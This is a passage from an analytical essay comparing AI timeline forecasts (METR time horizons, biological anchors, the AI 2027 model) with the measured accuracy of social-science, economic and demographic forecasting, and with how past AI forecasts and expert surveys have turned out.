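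METR's November tests included some tasks that call for more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, a gap of about five doublings. If horizons in real work were growing as fast as METR's, they would be only about a year and a half behind. But Naam found that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October, so the delay is getting longer. Four months is a short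 time to judge a trend by, and the extrapolations convert scores from other tests into METR's measure. Still, this kind of comparison would show whether the trend matters outside the test.

### Borrowing a target from biology

In 2020, before anyone had measured time horizons, Cotra wrote a draft report for Open Philanthropy, usually called "biological anchors", that forecast transformative AI from the amount of computing used to train the largest models. People could measure the trends behind that amount, but they didn't know how much computing would be enough. Evolution had produced human intelligence, so Cotra asked how much computing that had taken and used it as a target.

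Cotra's estimates of the computation needed to train a human-level AI depend on what is counted. A brain might do the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, and a person reaches 30 after about 10^9 seconds, so growing up takes about 10^24 operations. Counting everything that nervous systems did over the course of evolution gives about 10^41. Cotra had four more estimates between these two. Three assumed a model that does about as much computing as a brain, and differed in how long it takes to get feedback on the model's performance, since slower feedback means training requires more computation. The fourth based the model's number of adjustable parameters on the size of the human genome.

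She weighted the six according to how plausible she found them, which gave a probability for each amount of computing. She then projected how fast computers would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much companies would spend, and used these projections to estimate the chance that somebody could afford enough computing by each year. Her median was around 2050.

The two extremes are 17 orders of magnitude apart, or about 56 doublings. If the computing a company can afford doubles every year, after allowing for better algorithms, choosing one extreme over the other moves the forecast by about 56 years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the weights, which were her opinion. Yet the input she misjudged was the rate at which algorithms improve, which belonged to the part of the model that looked most measurable. That rate could be measured in principle, but this didn't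 help because nobody had measured it well.

Armstrong and Sotala had already criticized forecasts of this kind in 2012, calling them "Moore's law hence AI". They distinguished grind, the steady accumulation of work and money, from insight, the arrival of an unexpected idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind. A forecaster who says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain level of power assumes that grind is enough, and most such forecasters never argued for that assumption. Cotra did argue for it, and she reserved some probability that none of her anchors would be enough.

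### The AI 2027 model

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* used a job, rather than the brain, as its benchmark. Eli Lifland and his colleagues forecast when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the work of the best programmer at an AI company, only faster and more cheaply. In one of their two methods, they started from METR's horizons, guessed how long a horizon such a system would need, and projected when models would reach it. They also assumed that AI would speed up AI research in the meantime. In many of the model's simulated futures, horizons grew faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

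In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main target was this accelerating growth. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is close to the model's central estimate. The next takes 4.05, the one after that 3.65, and so on. Even infinitely many doublings add up to a limited time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

So horizons become infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028, whatever their starting length. A model that could manage only one-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon in the same month as one that could manage hour-long tasks. In these futures, the forecast hardly depends on the measurements it was supposed to be based on.

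What matters is the 10%, and titotal could find no good reason for that figure. Lifland and his colleagues had varied other inputs to reflect their uncertainty, but they used 10% every time. Small changes to it make a large difference:

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months until the horizon is infinite | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | September 2032 |
| 10% | 45 | December 2028 |
| 15% | 30 | September 2027 |

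Leaving this out made the forecast look more certain than it was.

Lifland thanked titotal, agreed that the critique had found some mistakes, and paid a $500 bounty for them. He didn't accept that the mistakes undermined the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and he challenged critics to produce a better model. He also defended the assumption that the doublings would speed up. He argued that an AI as good as people at everything should be able to finish any project people can, however long, but steady doubling never reaches an unlimited horizon. He added that going from one-year projects to two-year projects may take fewer new skills than going from one hour to two.

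Cotra has since made a similar point. She suspects that most software projects lasting many months are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat", so an AI that could reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to do much longer projects by dividing them up. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. These are decent reasons to expect some acceleration at some point, but they don't help anyone choose between 5% and 15%.

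*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that requiring the same 50% success rate from AI at every task length may understate how close it is to human performance, because people often fail at long tasks too. The post finds little support so far for accelerating growth in METR's own measure, but more when it compares AI with how reliably people do the same tasks.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its horizon at an 80% success rate was 25 minutes. A commenter in the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the accelerating line on *AI 2027*'s graph reached four hours by the end of that year. The modellers replied that they had fixed a bug in how the model handled AI speeding up research. The corrected version matched past data much better but GPT-5 slightly worse.

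If a time horizon of one hour in March 2025 doubled every 4.5 months, it would reach 22 hours by November 2026. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, it would reach 48 hours. METR's figure for November 2026 was 27 hours, which is closer to the constant rate. This is weak evidence because the tasks changed, and 20 months is too short to rule out acceleration that starts later.

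Lifland and his colleagues replaced the model in December 2025 with one that lets anybody enter their own assumptions online. Three months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) revised their forecasts for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

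Some of the revision came from METR's new data, which had persuaded the forecasters that horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every 5.5 months as they had assumed. But Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. He did this because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and no test had established either figure. At four months per doubling, that cut alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

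There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. This supports the feedback that *AI 2027* relied on, but it doesn't show that the pace will double again. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the estimate.

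### Imagining a different history

Armstrong and Sotala proposed a test for trends that nobody can fully explain. The forecaster imagines history going slightly differently in ways the model ignores, and asks whether the trend would have survived. If it would have, she is relying on little beyond the data; otherwise, she is making hidden assumptions.

They applied it to Robin Hanson's forecast that another economic revolution is due, which he based on the timing of the earlier ones. Suppose someone thinks that the industrial revolution needed Protestantism, and that Protestantism needed Martin Luther, who might easily have become a lawyer. She can't also believe that the industrial revolution was bound to happen roughly when it did. Hanson's model conflicted with many plausible beliefs of this kind. Moore's law did much better. It seemed to need only a market economy and the absence of major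 catastrophes, though the chip industry's habit of planning around it may have helped it hold.

METR's trend looks more fragile than Moore's law. It covers only seven years, and a handful of companies produced most of it. If investors had lost interest in AI in 2022, or if companies had trained their models mainly to write good prose, horizons on programming tasks would surely have grown more slowly. The trend line doesn't account for either possibility. Much of the recent growth came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, argued that this boost was temporary. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. By November 2026 the slowdown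 had not appeared.

Forecasters can make a trend more reliable by tying it to effort instead of time. Wright's law, for example, relates a technology's cost to how many units people have made so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on production with ones based on time, and found that they usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. The two methods give almost the same forecasts when production grows steadily, but different ones when it stalls. AI companies have used more computing every year, so it is hard to tell from past data whether horizons grow with time or with computing. If spending levelled off, a forecast based on computing would predict slower progress, while one based on time would overestimate it. But a forecaster using computing would also have to predict spending, which depends on investors and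 governments.

A trend can support a useful forecast even if it would have failed under other conditions, as long as the actual conditions sustain it for the period of the forecast. Heavy investment and successful training will probably continue for the few months until METR's next figure, but a forecast for 2035 needs them to continue for years.

### Measured and judged

A date for human-level AI based on time horizons depends on a chain of at least six numbers or assumptions:

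| Link | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| How long each task takes a person | Measured for most tasks, but more often guessed for the longest ones |
| How often a model completes it | Measured in repeated runs |
| How fast horizons have grown | Calculated, after someone chooses the tasks and the starting year |
| Whether the growth will continue | Judged, with some guidance from other technologies |
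| What horizon would replace programmers | Judged |
| How replacing programmers leads to AI that can do everyone else's work | Judged |

Someone forecasting next year's horizon needs only the first four links and can compare her forecast with the result within a year or so. She is therefore better placed than many social scientists, and Armstrong and Sotala's rule is too harsh in her case. A bad guess about the last two links could go unnoticed until human-level AI arrives or clearly fails to arrive. Better data on the first three links won't settle the last two. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

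## How well social scientists predict

Armstrong and Sotala used social science as their standard without measuring how well social scientists predict. Other researchers have measured this many times, before and since. Each test needs a baseline, because a forecaster who is right 90% of the time has shown no skill if someone who always says "nothing will change" is right 95% of the time.

### Political experts and superforecasters

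In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who analysed politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the results of tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 of them, mostly about the next one to five years. A typical forecast gave the probabilities that something, such as a government's debt, would rise, fall or stay about the same. Specialists were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields, and they struggled to beat forecasts that used only base rates.

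Many people remember the book for the joke that its experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reply that the book didn't show this. They add that it had no data on whether forecasts more than five years ahead are futile, so it can't support Kahneman and Klein's verdict on long-term political forecasting.

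Tetlock did find that some experts predicted better than others, and that how they thought mattered more than their credentials. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who used many ideas and changed their minds more easily. In 2011, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered with thousands of volunteers. After each year they picked the most accurate 2% and called them superforecasters.

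Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of these forecasters stayed in the top group the following year. If their scores had come from luck, nearly all of them would have dropped out. The questions were mostly about geopolitics and had answers within about a year, so this is good evidence of a lasting skill at short-range political forecasting. It doesn't show how far the skill extends to other subjects, such as AI, or to forecasts decades ahead.

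The team also improved on the average forecast. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a 2015 talk by Tetlock, the team gave extra weight to the best forecasters and then "extremized" the result, moving it away from 50%. To see why this can help, suppose two people start from even odds and each has a different clue that doubles the odds. Both forecast 67%, so their average is also 67%. But someone with both clues would put the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%. If both people have the same clue, 67% is already correct and extremizing makes the forecast worse.

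### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few of his experts about the more distant future, and in 2022 he could finally score their answers. In 1988 and 1997 he had given 13 and then 34 people a list of 21 possible nuclear powers. For each one they gave the probability that it would test a nuclear weapon and declare that it had one within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were:

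| Forecast | Always the base rate | Always "no change" | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

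The base-rate forecasts had an unfair advantage, because Tetlock and colleagues calculated them from what happened. Specialists in nuclear proliferation still beat them easily at 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to the others, compared with 52% and 13% from non-specialists. On borders, however, specialists did no better than non-specialists.

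This is real long-range skill, but the evidence for it is limited. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' success depends on three countries. The specialists also spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance, and they admit that this makes any general conclusion unsafe.

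A single event can change a forecaster's record considerably. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, and the others gave it 13%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. Had one broken out in that time, their average score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Even then, nobody could have told from the war alone whether 5% had been a sensible estimate.

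### Eighty-six teams against simple rules

Tetlock's experts forecast events, whereas the Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, asked social scientists to forecast gradual changes in American society, on subjects they often study. The 12 measures included life satisfaction, political polarization, support for the two main parties, and racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams received about three years of monthly data and made 359 forecasts, each covering the 12 months from May 2020.

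To compare such different measures, the organisers divided each team's average error by the average size of the change from one month to the next in the earlier data. A score of 1 means that the two were equal. Average scores ranged from about 1 for the easiest measure to almost 6 for the hardest.

The organisers also made forecasts using three simple rules: the historical average, a random walk from the latest figure, and a straight line through past data. The social scientists reliably beat all three on only one of the 12 measures, how strongly people said they associated careers with men. They did better than 802 members of the public on four measures, but the evidence for a difference was strong on only one of those, life satisfaction.

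The 120 teams in a second tournament, which had six more months of data, did better. They beat all three rules on five measures, all about racial or gender bias. But their errors on political polarization were about twice as large as the straight line's.

The timing was unlucky because many measures jumped at the start of the pandemic and then drifted back. As a result, forecasts for the first six months were worse than forecasts for the next six, although forecasts usually get worse further ahead. The random-walk benchmark was also based on calmer years. In a normal year the teams would probably have had smaller errors, but so would the simple rules.

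Roughly half the teams used no data model and relied on theory or intuition, and they were less accurate than teams that used the data. Simple statistical models were more accurate than complicated ones. Teams did better if they had a member who had published on the subject or had entered a forecasting tournament before, but a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Together, these features explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, far less than the choice of measure did. This fits Shanteau's view that performance depends mostly on the task.

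Psychologists have run many experiments on racial bias. An experiment might show that reading a particular story reduces people's bias for a week. To use this result to forecast the national average, a psychologist would also have to know how many people will read such stories next year, what else will happen to them and how long the effects last. The murder of George Floyd, just after the first tournament began, may have changed attitudes more than anything in the teams' models, though the organisers call this speculative.

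### Predicting experiments

Social scientists should have a better chance of predicting the experiments themselves. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) tested this with a dull task. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The 18 versions of the instructions offered different motives, such as money, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academic experts the results of three versions and asked them to predict the other 15.

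The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by only 5% of the average score. Individual experts missed by 8%, and the average forecast was better than 96% of them. Full professors did no better than junior ones, and having written a paper on the topic didn't help. The online workers were much worse at predicting the scores but just as good at ranking the treatments.

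A simple rule might also have achieved a correlation of 0.77. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, drew straight lines between the three results the experts had seen, assuming that workers cared only about how much they earned per point. This rule predicted about as well as the typical individual expert. Bowen didn't compare it with the experts' average forecast, which was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts.

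He also re-examined three studies in which behavioural scientists had predicted the effects of nudges, which are small changes meant to influence what people do:

| What the researchers tested | Average prediction | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 53 ways to get gym members to exercise | 2.5 more visits a week | One more visit every six weeks |
| 22 kinds of text message about flu vaccination | 4.5 more vaccinations per 100 people | 2.1 |
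| Trials by two large US "nudge units" | 5.0 percentage points more people acting as hoped | 1.6 |

In all three studies, someone who always predicted "no effect" would have had a much smaller average squared error than the experts, partly because the experts' individual guesses varied so much. In the flu study, the experts' average squared error was 64, against 4.8 for "no effect". But their guesses were too high by only 2.4 on average, which is about 6 when squared. Most of the 64 therefore came from disagreement among the experts, which averaging their guesses would have removed. Even then, they would have done only about as well as "no effect".

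Bowen points out that the test may have been unusually hard, since researchers tend to run experiments when the answer isn't obvious. But DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found a similar pattern in a larger collection of 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects, but their average forecast was "quite predictive" of the real ones. Experts in the field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and people who were more confident were less accurate.

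Forecasts can correlate with results and still be less accurate than predicting "no effect" every time. Suppose three programmes raise school attendance by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a forecaster predicts 2, 4 and 6. Her predictions correlate perfectly with the results, and a head teacher who followed her advice would choose the best programme. But her errors are 1, 2 and 3 points, the same as if she had predicted zero for all three. Forecasters who double every effect have the same squared error as if they had predicted zero, however well they rank the treatments. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collected the 53,298 forecasts, therefore suggests averaging a few people's forecasts and shrinking them towards realistic sizes.

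Experts can also predict which published findings other researchers will be able to reproduce. In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues had psychologists trade contracts that paid out if a particular study replicated, so the price served as a probability. The price was on the right side of 50% for 71% of the 41 studies with results. Michael Gordon and colleagues later combined four such projects and found that the markets had correctly predicted the outcomes of 73% of 103 findings. About half of the 103 findings had replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

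But this way of counting treats a price of 51 cents the same as a price of 95. Bowen scored the psychologists' individual forecasts from Dreber's project with the Brier score, which accounts for confidence. The psychologists averaged 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. They had given the typical study a 54% chance of replicating, whereas Bowen estimates the chance was 32%. Trading and averaging seem to have turned rather poor individual forecasts into useful collective ones.

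### Language models as forecasters

Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, even for studies that were unpublished when its training data ended. They had the model play many different Americans taking part in 70 survey experiments, and compared its answers under different conditions to predict 469 effects. Like the human forecasters, it ranked treatments well but exaggerated their effects. According to the economist Steve Bickley, it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Its correlations were lower on 606 effects from megastudies, which test many treatments at once, but so were those of human experts.

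Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, used a language model to predict the results of experiments carried out in everyday settings. Their system predicted 78% of 276 outcomes correctly, but it was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data.

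Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, took more care to prevent this. She gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, and used only studies whose results came out after each model's training data ended. The models had no access to the internet. For 862 results in 21 papers released since May 2026, the errors were:

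| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit of how much people differ. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053, which would be less than one point on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Some of the error came from the experiments themselves, because an experiment on a limited number of people measures the true effect imprecisely. After Vivalt allowed for this, where she had the data, the average squared error fell to 0.015. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of the ranges did.

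A few of the 21 papers account for much of the error, and the sample is small. The model still clearly outperformed a forecast of "no effect", which the behavioural scientists in Bowen's three nudge studies failed to do. The two tests used different experiments, so they don't show that the model would beat those scientists at the same task. Vivalt asks what economists gain from studies whose results they could have forecast this well, and suggests more ambitious ones.

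Several conditions make these forecasts easier. Forecasters have a precise description of the treatment and thousands of earlier experiments to learn from, and the result will arrive within a few months or years. Comparing a treated group with an untreated one also removes most other influences on people's behaviour from the result. If a recession hits during a study of job training, it affects both groups and the difference between them may hardly change, whereas someone forecasting next year's employment has to predict the recession as well.

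### Twelve thousand facts about a child

If experiments don't help much in forecasting what will happen outside them, very detailed data might. The Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), tested this by having teams predict individual life outcomes. Researchers had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000, interviewing the parents, testing the children and visiting their homes. The challenge gave 160 teams data on 4,242 of these families, with 12,942 variables covering birth to age nine.

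The teams had to predict six things about each family when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, how much material hardship the family faced and whether it had been evicted. The organisers gave the teams the answers for some families to build their models, and used other families to test the predictions.

They scored the models by R², the share of the variation between families that a model explains. A model that predicts the average for everyone scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The best models scored only about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than if the model predicted the average for everyone, because the error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained share, and the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89. With an R² of 0.05, it is less than 3% smaller.

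The organisers also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. Even with complicated machine-learning methods and thousands of extra variables, the best of the 160 teams did only slightly better.

This result shows that capable people can have excellent data, a clear target and a fair test and still predict badly. It doesn't show that nobody could ever predict these lives, because the teams had no data from between ages 9 and 15, and a survey can miss what matters most, such as a new friend or a helpful teacher. Salganik and colleagues also found that the teams' predictions were much closer to each other than to the truth, so forecasters who agree may simply be missing the same things.

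### Populations and recessions

Individual lives are hard to predict, but totals for large groups can be much easier. Suppose a million women each have a 10% chance of having a baby next year. Nobody can say which of them will, but the expected total is 100,000, and if the women's outcomes are independent, the actual total will rarely differ from that by more than 600.

To forecast a population, demographers start with the number of people of each age and sex. They apply death rates to each group and use birth rates for women of each age to add children. For a single country, they also add migrants. Then they make everyone a year older and repeat the calculation. A demographer who did this in 1975 for the year 2000 already knew a lot about the answer, because everyone who would be over 25 had been born, and so had most of the mothers of the children still to come.

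Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.15 billion, so the forecast was 3% too high. Judging the forecast by the total is slightly generous, because most people alive in 1975 would still be alive in 2000 anyway. The forecast increase was about 10% too large. Extending the growth rate of the early 1970s, just over 1.9% a year, would have given about 6.6 billion, making the increase about 20% too large. The demographers did better because they expected birth rates to keep falling.

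Population projections go wrong when many people change their behaviour at once. American demographers in the 1940s largely failed to foresee the baby boom. United Nations demographers expected South Korea's birth rate to recover, but by 2023 it had fallen to about 0.7 children per woman. Such mistakes change the total population slowly. If births worldwide unexpectedly fell by 10% next year, the population at the end of the year would be less than 0.2% smaller than projected.

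Prakash Loungani found that economists had predicted only two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year ahead. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters usually realised that a recession year would be worse than normal, but they badly underestimated how much worse until the year was almost over. Official and private forecasts were practically identical.

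The count of two in 60 is a little unfair, because economists usually publish a single figure for growth. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that the economy will shrink by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. If she publishes her average, which is growth of 1.5%, and a recession comes, she will appear to have missed it even though she gave it a 30% chance. But this doesn't excuse forecasts that were still far too optimistic after the recession had begun.

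Economists also predict recessions that don't happen. In October 2022 a model from Bloomberg Economics estimated a 100% chance of an American recession within a year. The economy kept growing, so the forecast got a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

Recessions are hard to predict partly because people's decisions depend on each other. When one company cuts its spending, its suppliers lose business and cut theirs. When millions of people decide independently, the surprises in their decisions mostly cancel out, but when everyone reacts to the same news, the surprises add up. Economists also find out late what is happening. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. And a forecast can change the outcome, for example if it persuades a central bank to cut interest rates.

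Demographers' long-range forecasts work because demographers can count the people who are already alive and because the total population changes slowly. Experiments have little to do with why they forecast better than economists. Nobody can run a trial on the world's population, and economists have run far more experiments than demographers have, but a hundred trials of job training barely help economists predict when the next recession will start.

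### Where this leaves the ranking

Armstrong and Sotala's point about experiments is a good reason to trust a forecast of how people will respond to a text message, if the forecaster has seen the results of similar trials. Experiments can make a field a science, but they aren't a good reason to trust its forecasts about whole societies, such as forecasts of polarization, a recession or a civil war, because those seldom rest on experimental results.

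AI forecasters would have to be remarkably bad for all their forecasts to rank below every prediction in the social sciences, because those predictions include the behavioural scientists' guesses about the gym and the economists' warnings of recession. An AI forecaster who only matched a simple rule, such as "the trend will continue", would do as well as most of the teams in the Forecasting Collaborative's first tournament.

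Forecasting next year's score on an AI test resembles those teams' task, since both extend a regular public measurement. If AI is like the social measures in the tournament, the most accurate experts will be those who use the data and keep their models simple, and many others will be less accurate than a straight-line extrapolation.

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are more like forecasts of recessions and border changes, which are among the hardest in social science. They concern a turning point, and forecasters have no long series of similar cases to learn from. They can therefore reasonably be trusted much less than population projections or forecasts of well-studied experiments. The most encouraging comparison is with Tetlock's proliferation specialists, who forecast well across 25 years without any experiments. But they were predicting which governments would build a weapon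 that others had already built, while AI forecasters must predict when somebody will build a machine that nobody yet knows how to make.

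## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasters have predicted AI systems' test scores, AI companies' revenues and mathematical proofs, as well as the arrival of human-level AI, and the dates for many of those predictions have now passed. The best-known predictions of the 1950s and 1960s were far too optimistic, while recent forecasts of what AI will be able to do have mostly been too cautious.

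### The early optimists

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Another founder, Marvin Minsky, wrote in 1967 that people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016) read many such predictions in their original context and concluded that people today often exaggerate how much hype there was at the time.

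Simon's most quoted forecast, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so he may not have meant human-level AI. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years. The article contains at least one careless error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald", and Minsky vehemently denied having made the forecast.

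Some early forecasts were badly wrong. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. But the people who published dates may not have been typical. Most early AI papers contain no forecast, and Muehlhauser suggests that doubters may have had less reason to write about the subject. When Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years.

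By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had realized how hard human-level AI would be to build. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The idea that AI researchers have always promised human-level AI too soon therefore rests largely on predictions that a few prominent people made over less than twenty years.

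### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the organisers gave participants incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

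The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. On four questions about AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
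| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Their skill at forecasting geopolitics doesn't seem to have helped them forecast AI.

The superforecasters and experts did not generally underestimate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

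Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, which favours simple rules, so this result is weak evidence about AI forecasts in particular.

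### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Each round asks when AI will reach milestones such as folding laundry or writing a history essay for school. Some respondents name years and others give probabilities for fixed dates. AI Impacts kept its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* nearly identical to the earlier rounds so that readers can compare the answers over time.

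In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the first two rounds in 2023. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 seemed to have done very well. By Alexander's count, they predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and got the year for the school essay, 2023, exactly right.

The forecasts from the 2022 survey looked very inaccurate. When Alexander wrote, AI had already met nine of the 32 milestones, all earlier than the researchers had expected. It had met some of them before the survey took place. For example, an AI beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones within about three months of the survey, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

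The tally of nine forecasts too late and none too early is less damning than it sounds, because the earliest date the researchers gave for any milestone was 2024, so no forecast could have proved too early by 2023. Eight of the nine milestones were met before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance of being met, which is stronger evidence against the forecasts. If the probabilities had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have been met that early.

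Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current date. Someone who always says "six years" would predict 2022 when asked in 2016, and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the event happens in 2023, her first forecast is off by one year and her second by five. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, which is halfway between no change and the six-year shift this habit would produce. The accuracy of the 2016 round was therefore probably partly luck.

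Researchers revised some dates sharply between 2016 and 2019. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed 296 researchers in 2019, who gave AI even odds of writing a bestselling novel by 2034. Respondents in 2016 had said 2059. Answers also depended on how AI Impacts worded the question. In 2016, researchers asked to name a year gave AI even odds of sorting unfamiliar images into classes by 2020, while those asked for a probability gave it the same odds by 2026.

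Optimists and pessimists might differ in their willingness to answer surveys. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for this bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that the respondents were unrepresentative, though within each group they may still have held different opinions from those who didn't respond.

### The monthly panel

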